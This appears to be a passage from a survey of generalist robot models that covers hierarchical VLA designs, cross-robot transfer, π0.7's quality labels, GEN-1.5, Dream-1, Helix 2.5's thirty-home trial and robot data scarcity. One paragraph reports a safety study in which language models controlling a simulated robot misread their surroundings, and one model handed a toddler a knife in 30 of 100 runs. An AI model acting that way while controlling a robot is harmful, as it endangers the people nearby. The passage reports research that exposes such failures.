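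NVIDIA divided its humanoid model in a similar way. In *GR00T N1* (2025), the VLM runs ten times a second and a flow-matching network produces 120 commands a second. The network generates sixteen actions at a time in four steps, which takes 64 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics card. Those actions last 133 milliseconds, so the next chunk can be ready before the current one runs out. Unlike Helix's controller, the network gets all its visual information through the VLM, so between the VLM's updates it can respond to changes in the robot's posture but not to anything new in the images.

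GR00T N1 has separate input and output layers for each type of robot. These layers convert between that robot's joints and a common internal format, so a single arm and a humanoid with two hands can share the rest of the network.

*Physical AI* (2026), an overview of the field, finds that most current generalist VLAs add a smaller flow-matching or diffusion network to a VLM. In GR00T N1, the added network is separate enough to have its own size and speed. In π0, the added network, called the action expert, is more closely tied to the VLM because it is a second set of weights within the same transformer. Black, Galliker and Levine point out that the two-speed design limits the fast network to a small size.

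### Which design choices matter

Companies usually change the network, the data and the robot at once, so it is seldom clear which change helped. *What Matters in Building Vision-Language-Action Models for Generalist Robots* (Li, Li et al., 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in February 2026) reports more than 600 experiments that varied these choices separately. Many used CALVIN, a simulated table with one robot arm. The arm receives five instructions in a row, and the score is the average number it completes, from 0 to 5.

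The researchers first compared types of input and output, using four VLMs as the starting point:

| VLM | Bins, current images only | Continuous output, current images only | Continuous output, with history |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 1.85 | 2.37 | 2.71 |
| Flamingo | 1.22 | 1.30 | 4.09 |
| KosMos | 0.55 | 4.09 | 4.49 |
| PaliGemma | 0.44 | 4.04 | 4.42 |

With every VLM tested, predicting continuous actions worked better than choosing from discrete bins, and including history improved the results. The models with history processed each past moment separately and combined the results in an added network. Feeding past images and actions into the VLM as one long sequence worked less well, perhaps because VLMs don't encounter that format in pretraining.

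Li and colleagues conclude that continuous actions are better than tokens, but they made their tokens by plain binning. Since π0 with FAST, which also uses tokens, matched π0 with flow matching, the binning probably caused the poor results. Part of the gap may also come from how the models executed their chunks. PaliGemma's continuous version scored 4.04 when it executed whole chunks and 3.06 when it executed only the first action of each, though even 3.06 is far above 0.44.

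The most surprising result is that averaging did little harm. With PaliGemma, flow matching scored 3.68 in an unfamiliar scene and ordinary squared error scored 3.57, while in a familiar scene they scored 4.09 and 4.04. Figure also trained Helix by ordinary regression. The argument about the bottle is mathematically sound, so such even splits are probably rare in these tasks. Once the hand has started to the left, nearly all the demonstrations that match the current images continue to the left. Flow matching should help more where people's methods differ, as they might with a crumpled shirt.

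How the robot used its chunks mattered much more. In the unfamiliar scene, the flow-matching model scored 3.68 when it executed whole chunks, 3.14 when it averaged overlapping ones, and 2.45 when it executed only the first action of each. In the familiar scene, averaging did as well as executing whole chunks. However, CALVIN's objects mostly stay where they are, so reacting late hardly lowers a robot's score.

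A separate action expert like the one in π0 raised the flow-matching score from 3.68 to 3.84 in the unfamiliar scene but lowered it from 4.10 to 3.84 in the familiar one. Li and colleagues suggest that separate weights preserve what the VLM learned from the web, while a single set can adapt more fully to the training scenes. The expert would therefore benefit a robot meant for strangers' homes, though one that stays in a single factory might work better without it.

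The evidence on which VLM to start from is weaker. In Li and colleagues' comparison, KosMos and PaliGemma did best, which they attribute to the models' extensive pretraining on images and text. *VLM4VLA* (2026) argues that the study did not implement the VLMs consistently. *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026) compared three VLMs on real robots and found that larger ones were not uniformly better. Only PaliGemma2 folded any shirts.

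Li and colleagues also tested whether recordings from other robots help. Adding a large public collection of these recordings to the training data made little difference on familiar tasks, while extra recordings from the same robot helped even when they showed different tasks. The collection was more useful when demonstrations were scarce. With only ten per CALVIN task, pretraining on the collection improved success on single tasks by 17.2%.

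## Carrying skills over to new tasks and new robots

In Li and colleagues' experiments, recordings from other robots helped little with familiar tasks. A generalist needs them mainly for unfamiliar ones. A test can involve a new room, object, task or robot. In the cup example, the training data may include nothing from that kitchen, or the cup may have an odd shape. The instruction may be to hang the cup on a hook when every recording ends at the sink. The model may also be controlling an arm it has never controlled.

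A new room mainly changes the camera images, while the movements stay much the same. A new object can require a different grip. A new task requires a different movement, or known movements in a new order. The same command has a different effect on a new robot, because arms differ in length, weight and joints. Developers call a test "zero-shot" even when the task and the robot are both familiar and only the combination is new.

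### Pooling recordings from many robots

Li and colleagues used Open X-Embodiment, a collection that 34 laboratories assembled in 2023 from 60 existing datasets. It held more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robots. The project's researchers converted the recordings to a common format and retrained Google's RT-1 and RT-2 on a mixture of them.

The gains were largest where a laboratory had little data of its own. On five small datasets, the retrained RT-1 succeeded about 50% more often, in relative terms, than the methods the laboratories had developed for their own robots. It gained nothing on large datasets, apparently because the network was too small to absorb that much variety, but the much larger RT-2 did benefit.

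The researchers then gave Google's robot tasks that were missing from its own recordings but present in those of a different, cheaper arm. The original RT-2 succeeded in 27% of attempts and the retrained one in 76%. When the researchers left the cheaper arm's recordings out of the training data, the rate fell to 43%, which means that much of the improvement came from those recordings. The model had still trained on recordings from Google's robot, and the project did not test robots that were missing from the collection altogether.

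Later developers combined the pooled data with their own. Physical Intelligence, for example, trained π0 on Open X-Embodiment and on dexterous tasks recorded on eight of its own robots.

### π0.5: new homes, known chores

π0.5 (April 2025) concerns the room and, in some tests, the object. Physical Intelligence put wheeled two-armed robots in homes that had supplied no training data and had them put away dishes, make beds and clear bedroom floors. The model had trained on chores like these, and the company was not aiming for new skills. Figure's trial in 30 unfamiliar homes had the same design.

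Only about 400 hours of the training data came from the kind of robot used in the tests. The company measured the value of the other sources by retraining the model without each of them. Success here is the share of individual steps completed, such as one object reaching its proper place:

| Training data | Tests classed as in-distribution | Unfamiliar kinds of objects |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 83% | 94% |
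| Without images and text from the web | 82% | 74% |
| Without recordings from the robots used for π0 | 67% | 49% |
| Without recordings from fixed robots in many other homes | 57% | 31% |

Web data mattered only for unfamiliar objects, where it helped the model identify what the instruction referred to. Recordings from other robots mattered for both familiar and unfamiliar objects, and had a larger effect than web data. The two columns don't show that unfamiliar objects are easier than familiar ones, because the tests also differed in other ways.

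The company also varied the number of homes in the training data. With about 100 homes, the model performed almost as well as a version trained in the test homes. For these chores, training in enough different homes largely removes the disadvantage of working in a new one. The remaining errors would occur in a familiar kitchen too, and they accumulate over a long task. If each item reaches its place 83% of the time and the errors are independent, the robot puts away all ten of ten items in about 16% of attempts.

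### π0.7: a longer prompt

Physical Intelligence's next major model, π0.7 (April 2026), addresses new tasks and new pairings of task and robot. The network has about five billion weights and works much like π0. Earlier models received camera images and a short instruction such as "clean the kitchen". The largest change is that Ai and colleagues added three more kinds of information to this input.

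One is an instruction for the current step, such as "open the fridge door". Either a person or a second network trained to choose steps can supply it.

Another is a set of goal images, which show how the scene should look from the robot's own cameras a few seconds later. In training, many of these were real frames from later in the same recording. At run time, a separate image generator with 14 billion weights produces them from the current view and the step instruction. Generating a set takes 1.25 seconds on four data-centre graphics cards, and a new set is generated whenever the step changes or four seconds have passed. A goal image can show where the gripper should hold the fridge handle, which the words don't specify. It also makes prediction easier, because the model only has to find the movement that leads from the current view to the goal image.

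The third addition is a set of labels describing how well each recording went. They give its length in time steps, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot was making a mistake at a given moment. A prompt for peeling vegetables might specify 8,000 steps (2 minutes and 40 seconds at 50 steps a second), quality 5 and no mistake.

### Why labels make poor recordings useful

Robot developers usually discard clumsy demonstrations because an imitation learner copies them. If *q* is the quality of a recording, a model trained without labels learns this mixture:

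p(action | situation) = Σ_q p(q | situation) · p(action | situation, q)

Suppose 30% of the recordings show a careful grip on a shirt collar and 70% a sloppy one. A model that learns the mixture perfectly will grip sloppily 70% of the time. If the input also includes labels, such as a quality score *q*, the model learns p(action | situation, *q*) separately for each score, and engineers can ask for *q* = 5. When π0.7 runs, its labels always request the top quality score, no mistakes, and a length shorter than 85% of the recordings for that task. For difficult tasks, the software also compares the movements the model would produce with and without the labels, and exaggerates the difference.

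The sloppy 70% of recordings still show what crumpled shirts look like and how cloth moves when a gripper pulls it, so discarding them would remove useful information along with the sloppy grips. What the model learns from them can also help it fold well, because it uses the same weights at every quality level. Ai and colleagues tested this by training eight models on the best 30%, 50%, 80% or all of a set of laundry recordings, each with and without quality labels. Performance kept rising as worse recordings were added with labels, but without labels, more data could make the model worse.

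The labels also let the team train on recordings of its earlier models, including their failures. Some of those models were specialists that had each learned a single task by reinforcement learning, so π0.7, like Gato, got part of its skill from specialists. π0.7 matched these specialists at making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry, and it completed more boxes and more laundry per hour. It got worse at all of these tasks when the team removed either the labels or the recordings.

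### Folding shirts on the wrong robot

In one group of tests, Ai and colleagues gave robots tasks that only other robots had demonstrated:

| Task | Source of the recordings | Robot tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | Several kinds of robots | Small two-armed robot | π0.5, π0.6 and π0.7 all did well |
| Putting a bag in a backpack; nesting containers | Two large UR5e industrial arms | Small two-armed robot | π0.5 did badly, π0.6 and π0.7 well |
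| Putting shirts in a bag | Small two-armed robot | One UR5e arm | π0.7 clearly ahead |
| Folding towels and shirts | Small two-armed robot | Two UR5e arms | π0.7 folded both, and did better with goal images |

Folding was the hardest of these. The UR5e arms are longer and much heavier than the arms used to collect the folding data, and they stand at the sides of the table instead of along one edge. On the smaller robot, operators usually tilt the gripper to pin the cloth against the table. On the UR5e, π0.7 brought the gripper straight down, which suits the larger arms better, so it wasn't replaying the recorded motion. The model had already trained with the UR5e, though only on tasks other than folding.

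For comparison, the team recruited ten of its most experienced operators, who had spent an average of 375 hours controlling robots remotely. None had folded a shirt with the UR5e, and each made three attempts without practice. The operators succeeded 80.6% of the time, and π0.7, when given goal images, succeeded 80% of the time. With credit for partly finished folds, the operators scored 90.9% and π0.7 scored 85.6%.

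With thirty attempts, the margin of error is roughly fourteen percentage points either way, so the near-tie could hide a sizeable difference in either direction. (Thirty attempts also can't produce exactly 80.6%, so the actual count must differ slightly from the one described.) The model matched the operators who would otherwise have recorded its training data, but they were working through a machine they found awkward, and almost any adult can do the same job with cloth by hand. The result is still valuable because it suggests that developers could record demonstrations on light, cheap arms instead of heavy industrial ones, where recording is slow and expensive.

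### An air fryer and two reversed chores

π0.7 could do some short new tasks on request. It pressed the plunger of a French press, scooped rice into a cooker, spun a desk fan and wiped headphones, although the company had collected no robot recordings for any of these.

The robot needed coaching for longer tasks. Nobody had recorded it cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, and asking for it in one sentence didn't work, so a person talked the robot through it one step at a time: open the air fryer, pick up the sweet potato, put it in, close the air fryer. Earlier models did very badly even with coaching because they didn't follow the steps. The team then used the coaching sessions to train the network that chooses steps. With that network, the robot did roughly as well as it had with a live coach, without anyone recording new movements for the task. It learned the order of the steps from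 the coaching and the movements from elsewhere in its training data.

Two further tests required the robot to reverse tasks from its training data. In that data, clearing a table always meant putting rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. Ai and colleagues told the robot to put seven dishes in the bin and five pieces of rubbish in the tub. They also asked it to move a plate from the microwave to the fridge, when every recording of that chore went from the fridge to the microwave. A model that had only learned what usually happens in each scene would ignore these instructions, and earlier models did struggle. π0.7 did much better on both tests, although it depended on goal images for the microwave task. The tests used only familiar objects and movements, so they are good evidence that the instruction controls the behaviour, but not that the model can produce a new movement.

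### Does recombination count as generality?

Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks in its training data, and 60 to 80% of the time on unseen tasks or unseen pairings of task and robot. They also admit that it is hard to establish that something is unseen, because their dataset is so large that a related movement may be in it under another label or as an incidental part of another task. For example, appliances similar to the air fryer did appear in videos of people and in outside datasets. They write that the model may mostly be remixing what it has learned, and argue that this is the essence of generalizing to new tasks.

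One of their experiments supports the claim that variety produces this ability. They trained one version of π0.7 without the most varied fifth of the robot data and another without a randomly chosen fifth. Both had the same amount of data, but the version without the varied fifth did far worse on the short new tasks. The experiment doesn't show whether the varied fifth taught the model to combine skills or simply contained tasks very similar to the test tasks. To find out, the team would have to identify and remove those similar tasks, which it says is difficult in practice.

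Twenty movements, fifty objects and ten destinations make 20 × 50 × 10 = 10,000 possible instructions. Recording examples of every instruction is impractical, but a robot that can recombine what it has learned needs only enough recordings to cover the eighty parts. Language models also answer new questions largely by combining familiar pieces, so if that counts as generality in a language model, it should count in a robot too.

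A language model's training data contains the words and argument steps needed for most of what people ask of it, but a robot's stock of movements is limited to what somebody has recorded. A robot cannot tie a knot by combining picking up, wiping and pouring. Recombination therefore gives robots real generality across tasks, but only within the limits of the recorded movements. *RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark for robot controllers, includes eight tasks that test this ability with new instructions whose required skills appear in the training data in other contexts. A harder test would also require skills that are absent from the training data.

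### GEN-1.5: a banana for a brush

The closest thing to such a test came in August 2026. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a robot model that had been training for more than eight months on physical activities recorded in homes, warehouses, factories and elsewhere. The company's previous model, GEN-1, was pretrained without robot recordings, so, according to Generalist AI, it had to adapt to the robot and the task at the same time.

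The researchers fine-tuned GEN-1.5 on five minutes of people sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush. When they gave the robot a banana instead, it swept with the banana. Only the object was new, since a banana held sideways works much like a brush. When they gave it a dustpan, the robot got the block onto the pan, lifted it and tipped the block into the bowl. This was a larger departure from the training task because it requires a different sequence of contacts from sweeping.

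Generalist AI searched descriptions of 1.9 million scenes from the pretraining data and found nothing that closely resembled this use of a dustpan. Searching is better than relying on memory, but it can miss a similar movement that was described differently. The videos show that the model can improvise, but not how often, because the company gives no success rate for either tool.

The company measured how quickly GEN-1.5 picks up new tasks. Researchers placed one demonstration, 3 to 12 seconds long, in the model's 30-second memory without changing its weights. Across ten short tasks, such as opening a zip or taking money out of a wallet, the robot succeeded 59% of the time. With five minutes of demonstrations per task and ten small updates to the weights, it reached 83%. Those updates changed the weights by less than 0.15%, and the company compares the process to reminding the model of something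 it nearly knows. If that comparison is right, GEN-1.5 is also recombining movements it has already learned, and it has learned so many that a few seconds of demonstration can indicate which ones to use.

The company hadn't trained for this ability and doesn't know why it appeared. Li (2026) reports in *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展* that Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at NVIDIA, suspects uncut recordings explain part of the robot's ability to recover and change its approach. Such recordings show people making mistakes and then correcting them. π0.7 also benefited from imperfect recordings, but only when they were labeled. Li notes that Generalist AI has not published a full training recipe, which makes Fan's explanation difficult to test.

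### Dream-1: a robot absent from the training data

In each of these results, the model had data from the robot involved. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) claims that Dream-1, which the company began renting out in October starting at $3 an hour, can work on a robot it had no data from. Dream-1 is a world action model, which means it predicts both the robot's movements and video of what will happen.

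The same team had built a forerunner, DreamZero. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) reports that DreamZero generalized to new tasks and places more than twice as well as the best vision-language-action models, and adapted to a new robot with 30 minutes of recordings. Ten to twenty minutes of video of other robots or people, with no record of motor commands, improved its success on unseen tasks by a relative 42%. Such video can help because it shows how objects move, regardless of who or what moves them.

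Dream-1 drops the 30 minutes, partly because it outputs positions for the grippers instead of commands for a particular set of joints, according to 吕 (2026), in *机器人行业“鸡生蛋”难题，被前英伟达团队撕开一道口子*, an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Each robot's own software then works out how its joints can reach those positions. Physical Intelligence had found no clear difference between gripper positions and joint commands on its earlier models, but the robots in that comparison were already in the training data. A model that has never controlled a particular arm cannot predict what a command to the arm's third joint will do, whereas "ten centimetres to the left" means the same on any robot.

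Dream Labs shows the model controlling 27 unseen robots in simulation and a range of real ones, including the PR2, a research robot released 18 years ago. Outside testers had it stack cups, fold a box and pull out a tissue, with the robot, task and place all new to it. However, the company chose which simulated clips to show and describes the results as "early signs". In its evaluation, Dream-1 scored an average of 59% per task. 吕 cautions that this is not a success rate for real homes or factories. The score also isn't comparable with GEN-1.5's 59%, because the tasks and scoring differ.

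Dream-1 also works with a narrower range of bodies than its slogan implies. It is meant for robots with two arms and simple pincer grippers. According to the Yicai article, walking and other travel, dexterous hands and whole-body control are outside the model's scope. Because the model doesn't plan the path of the whole arm, it can fail when an obstacle is in the way, a joint reaches its limit, or the robot's proportions are too unusual. For such cases the company offers to fine-tune the model on a few demonstrations. Dream-1 therefore carries skills between robots whose grippers can do roughly the same things, but not skills that depend on fingers, which gripper positions can't describe.

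### General models on borrowed bodies

By late 2026, some of the best results on unfamiliar robots came from models not built for robots. General-purpose language models hold the top two places in an index of robot controllers in Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), ahead of every dedicated design, although most of the real-robot tasks it tracks remain unsolved. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes how an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture, with impressive results after five rounds. This was a single demonstration by the model's own developer, and small errors matter little in painting, but it suggests that broad knowledge and the ability to correct an earlier attempt can replace some robot data.

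Good judgement carried over less well. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models on the same six everyday situations, both as written hypotheticals and with the model controlling a simulated robot. In writing, the models nearly always behaved safely. When controlling the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so the figure doesn't predict how often this would happen in a home. The results do show that a model can apply the right rule in writing and still break it when controlling a robot because it has misunderstood its surroundings.

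## Robot training data: how little exists and what can replace it

A general-purpose model can give a robot broad knowledge from text and pictures, which contain no motor commands. Somebody has to record the commands, and robotics companies have recorded very little compared with the text that language models train on.

### The 100,000-year gap

In the 2025 *Science Robotics* editorial *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, roboticist Ken Goldberg of the University of California, Berkeley, estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view everything that a large vision-language model trains on. The largest robot dataset reported by then held about one year of recordings.

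A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Suppose a language model trains on 15 trillion tokens, a token is three quarters of a word, and a person reads 250 words a minute:

15 × 10¹² × 0.75 / 250 = 4.5 × 10¹⁰ minutes ≈ 86,000 years

That is reading day and night, and images would add more.

This conversion treats an hour of reading and an hour of robot recording as equal amounts of data, which is doubtful. An hour of reading at this speed covers 20,000 tokens, while an hour of folding shirts with two arms produces about 190,000, even after compression with FAST and without counting the camera images. Measured in tokens, the gap is about ten times smaller. In *机器人“ChatGPT时刻”最快两年！*, 董 reports a comparable estimate from July 2026 by Yao Maoqing of the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, who said robot datasets were more than 10,000 times smaller than those of leading language models.

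Goldberg's comparison also assumes that a robot needs about as much experience as a language model. In The Robot Report's interview *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he says he suspects it needs more. But a robot model built on a vision-language model doesn't start from nothing, and π0.5 worked in unfamiliar homes after only about 400 hours of recordings from the type of robot it controlled. The 100,000-year figure therefore shows how small robot datasets are, but it is a poor guide to how long robots will take to catch up. Yao guesses that robots will need 100 million hours of data, or about 11,400 years, to follow open-ended instructions and succeed at common tasks 70 to 80% of the time.

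### Where recordings come from

In teleoperation, a person steers the robot remotely while software records the camera images and the exact position of every joint. The recordings match the robot's body perfectly, but eight hours of work produce at most eight hours of data. If 10,000 operators each had a robot and worked 2,000 hours a year, they would record about 2,300 years of data annually and need 44 years to reach 100,000 years of data.

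*Universal Manipulation Interface* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to collect training data without a robot. People do tasks with a hand-held gripper that has a camera on it, and software works out the gripper's path from the video. The device is cheap and works in any kitchen, but a human arm can follow paths that a robot's arm can't, so developers have to check which recordings a robot could reproduce. The recordings also contain no data on walking or using individual fingers.

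Simulation supplies exact motor commands in any quantity and works well for walking, flying and even backflips, but Goldberg calls it "notoriously unreliable" for manipulation. Friction depends on microscopic differences between surfaces, and objects deform slightly where a gripper presses on them. Both are very hard to measure and model, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

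Robots can also record their own work. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, gathered 22 years of recordings in four years while its machines handled more than 100 million packages. That is much more than the one-year dataset, but it covers a narrow range of tasks. Varied recordings would have to come from general-purpose robots, which nobody will deploy until they work well. Goldberg proposes combining learned models with conventional engineering, such as geometric motion planning, so that robots can do one job profitably and then expand to similar ones. Failed attempts can be useful too, as they were for π0.7 when its developers labelled them.

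The largest potential source is video of people. YouTube alone holds about 35,000 years of video, by Goldberg's count. But ordinary footage doesn't record precise movements in three dimensions, and video can't record touch. Figure argues in *Project Go-Big* that humanoids are well placed to learn from such footage because they see and move much as people do.

Figure now pays people to upload videos of everyday activities through an app called Index. The uploads reached 35 minutes of video every second in early September, according to *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. That is 50,400 hours a day, or about 2,100 years of video per year. The company plans to expand collection a hundredfold, and at that rate it would gather 100,000 years of video in under six months. The main problem may therefore soon no longer be a shortage of data, if an hour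 of video of people is roughly as useful for training as an hour of robot data.

Raw video needs a lot of preparation. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Open-HumanWAM*, started with 104,000 hours of first-person video and kept 50,000. They removed footage in which the hands were out of view, the estimated positions jumped, or little was happening. They then described each hand with eight numbers: three for its position, four for its orientation and one for how far it was open. The last number comes from the distance *d* between the tips of the thumb and index finger:

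g = (d − d_closed) / (d_open − d_closed)

with anything below 0 or above 1 cut off at those limits. If 1 centimetre counts as closed and 9 centimetres as open, a gap of 5 centimetres becomes 0.5. This puts a human hand and a two-fingered gripper in the same format, but it discards what the other three fingers were doing.

### Which sources help

Most developers mix several of these sources, which makes it hard to tell what each one contributes. Lin, Arora and colleagues tested the sources separately in *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (Robotics: Science and Systems, 2026). They began with 523 hours of recordings from the target robots, added one kind of data at a time, and compared 89 policies in 58,000 simulated trials and 2,835 real ones.

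| Added data | Effect on unfamiliar scenes, tasks and instructions |
|---|---|
| Pictures with text about objects and positions | Clear improvement |
| Written descriptions of the robot's own recordings | Clear improvement |
| Recordings from other robots | Clear improvement, mostly from use in an early phase of training |
| Written descriptions of videos of people | Clear improvement |
| Movement codes that a network extracted from video | Helped only when robot data was scarce |
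| The robot's own movements, compressed into tokens | No significant benefit |

None of the additions significantly changed performance on familiar tasks, but combining the four useful ones raised success on unseen simulated tasks to 72.6%. After fine-tuning on 200 demonstrations of each of three long new tasks, the combined model completed 90.2% of the work on average. It was also more precise than a model pretrained only on robot data, which often failed to line up a bottle cap or grasp a transparent cup.

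In this study, videos of people helped when the researchers turned them into text but did little as a source of movement data. One possible reason is that the study used only 2,271 hours of such video. The movement codes were also crude. Lin and colleagues did not track the hands, and they suggest that detailed hand movements may be more useful.

### Helix 2.5 in thirty homes

Figure's September 2026 trial in 30 unfamiliar homes was a much larger test of human video. The company rented the homes, all around San Francisco Bay. It had already fine-tuned separate versions of its model, Helix 2.5, to put away toys, fold towels and make beds in other places. The toys, towels and bedding in the trial were also new to Helix, and an AI model and then a person had checked them against the chore recordings to make sure. The robots used the sofa and bed in each home and folded towels on a surface already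 there.

A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole chore. Depending on the chore, it had to put all 13 to 15 toys in a basket, fold four towels and put them in a basket, or place both pillows and both upper corners of the duvet at the head of the bed and smooth out the duvet. It had one minute per toy and three minutes per towel. If a person stepped in for safety, the trial counted as a failure.

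Figure ran the same trials with a second model, which had the same design and the same chore recordings but no pretraining on Index. 박 (2026), in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, copied the counts from the company's chart:

| Chore | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Putting away toys | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
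| Making beds | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| Total | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure's text gives the lower total as 9%, although the counts work out at 8.3%.

The all-or-nothing scoring makes the robots look clumsier than they were. A robot that puts away all 14 toys in 40% of trials succeeds with about 94% of individual toys, assuming each toy is an independent attempt. The same calculation gives 89% for each towel.

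The usual 95% confidence interval for the total is

0.564 ± 1.96 × √(0.564 × 0.436 / 420) = 0.564 ± 0.047

or 52 to 61%. This is too narrow, because the formula treats the 420 trials as independent. They took place in only 30 homes, an average of 14 in each, and trials in the same home share its lighting, floors and furniture. If a bed is too close to the wall for the robot to get round, it will probably cause trouble every time. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the variance by

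1 + (m − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of trials per home and ρ is the correlation between results in the same home. The totals don't reveal ρ. If it were 0.1, the variance would be 2.3 times as large and the interval would run from 49 to 64%. If it were 0.3, the interval would run from 46 to 67%. Either way, 8% is far outside the range, so the benefit of pretraining is not a statistical accident.

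The model without Index started from random weights, whereas most robot models, including Figure's previous one, start from a vision-language model. The trial therefore shows that human video is much better than no pretraining, but not how much it adds to the usual vision-language pretraining. The model also probably didn't learn the three chores simply by watching thousands of people do them. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* reports that none of the three made up more than 1.9% of the Index data.

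### The rivals' objection

Two people from competing companies dismissed the result, according to 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026). Nikolai Ensslen, who is developing humanoid robots, praised Figure for publishing its success rate but said the number proved that imitation learning does not generalize. In his view, a system generalizes only if it works every time in a new place, and Helix 2.5 failed in 44% of trials. Tony Zhao of Sunday Robotics, who co-developed the cheap two-armed robots that popularized action chunks, objected that useful work requires reliability as well as generalization.

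Zhao's point is sound, but Ensslen's definition combines how well a robot does a task with how well it generalizes, and these are better kept apart. A robot that makes 56% of beds in new homes may also make only 56% in homes it knows, in which case it generalizes well but is bad at making beds. Testing a robot in both settings would show whether this is so. Figure has published a similar comparison. 爱范儿 reports that Helix 2.5, with half as much data for the chore, had the same success rate in new homes as the previous model, Helix 02, had at the one site where it had trained. This suggests that many of the failures would have happened in a familiar home too, though testing one model in both settings would be more convincing.

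The choice of homes is a better reason for caution. A reporter for 极客公园 thought the homes still looked like 30 well-lit show homes. Rented houses vary in layout, but they may lack the clutter of a family home, such as charging cables, stray Lego and half-finished projects.

### Does more data bring predictable gains?

Figure also claims to have found a **scaling law**, a regular relationship between the amount of training data and performance. Such laws let language-model developers estimate what a larger training run will achieve before they pay for it. Generalist AI made a similar claim in 2025 for GEN-0, its first GEN model, relating data, model size and computation to later performance on robot tasks. LingBot-VLA (2026), from the Chinese company Ant Group, provided evidence from real robots, on which its success rate kept rising as its developers increased the training data from 3,000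 to 20,000 hours.

Figure trained four models, each on twice as much Index data as the last, and the error in predicting a robot's next movement fell each time. Extrapolating from the first three models' errors predicted the fourth's to within 0.54% of the total change. This is impressively regular, but a small improvement in predicting recorded movements doesn't guarantee a proportional improvement at tasks such as making beds.

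Ma and colleagues pretrained models on 100 to 50,000 hours of human video, gave them all the same robot training, and measured their task success in simulation. In conditions that differed from the robot training, each doubling of the video hours raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. The gain was larger when the extra hours brought new tasks and scenes than when they added more of the same.

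Tests on real robots also showed gains. With a different tablecloth and lighting, average success on four tasks was 2.5% without the human video and 67.5% with it. In a separate experiment, adding 45,900 hours of human video to 14,600 hours of robot recordings raised success across 20 tasks from 20.0% to 30.5%, without further training for those tasks.

On a logarithmic trend, each equal gain requires doubling the data. In that last experiment, the total data roughly quadrupled, and each of the two doublings added about five points. At that pace, reaching 90% would take nearly twelve more doublings, or about 200 million hours. Two data points can't establish a trend, and these two involve different kinds of data, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, but it is close to Yao's 100 million hours. Index would need about ten years to collect that much at its September rate, or under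 six weeks after the planned hundredfold expansion, although filtering would remove some of it.

### World action models

The models in *Open-HumanWAM* are world action models, like Dream-1. A standard VLA learns only which movement *a* fits the current images *o* and the instruction *g*, while a world action model also learns to predict the images *o′* that will follow:

p(o′, a | o, g) = p(o′ | o, g) · p(a | o, o′, g)

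The first factor is a forecast, which for the cup in the kitchen might be a short video of a gripper closing on the handle. The second factor is the movement that would turn the present view into the forecast one. Only the second needs recorded movements for training, so a video without them can still train the first. This is how DreamZero, the forerunner of Dream-1, could learn from video of people.

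Ma and colleagues use two connected networks, one for the video and one for the movements. They tried one arrangement that follows the equation above and another that isolates the two predictions from each other, and both produced the same kind of logarithmic trend. Much of the benefit may therefore come from what the network learns about objects while it is trained to forecast, even if the robot doesn't use a forecast when it moves.

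A later version, HumanWAM-Goal, also takes in a picture of the desired result. Changing the picture changed what the robot did, with no change to the model's weights. This version was trained on robot recordings as well as tens of thousands of hours of human video, and the recordings helped mainly in harder conditions. On a simulated test with clutter and altered lighting, it succeeded 84.6% of the time after fine-tuning, compared with 68.9% for the version pretrained on human video alone. In tidy conditions, the two were nearly equal, at 92.7% and 92.1%.

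### Will more data be enough?

Goldberg accepts that large learned models will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but he disagrees with enthusiasts about when. In 2025 he did not expect humanoid surgeons or butlers within ten years, partly because he thought precise hand movements could not be recovered from video in the foreseeable future. The results from Figure and from Ma and colleagues weaken that argument, because they show that imprecise estimates of hand movements are useful in large quantities. The results don't show whether such estimates are good enough for a task like changing a light bulb, one of his examples.

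Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has a more basic objection. He points out that a four-year-old has been awake for only about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry 2 megabytes a second, the child has received

16,000 × 3,600 × 2 MB ≈ 115 million MB

which is roughly as much data as the text that a large language model trains on. Yet 16,000 hours is less than a third of the human video in *Open-HumanWAM*, and the child can put a cup in a sink. LeCun concludes that current methods learn the wrong thing from their data. Most details of a future scene, such as the exact pattern of ripples in the sink, are unpredictable, so he wants networks to predict an abstract summary of what will happen and ignore the rest.

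The success rates of world action models that generate video, an obvious target of this criticism, have continued to rise with more data. LeCun's alternative also needs a lot of video. V-JEPA 2 (2025), a Meta model built on his approach, trained on more than a million hours of it from the internet. It then needed only about 62 hours of robot recordings to pick up and place objects in laboratories absent from its training data. Both sides therefore expect robots to learn mostly from video, but they disagree about what a network should predict from it.

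## Hands, touch and contact

Video of people at work shows how their hands move but not how hard they press. Force may matter little for putting toys in a basket, but it can determine whether a key opens a lock.

### Picking up a key and turning it

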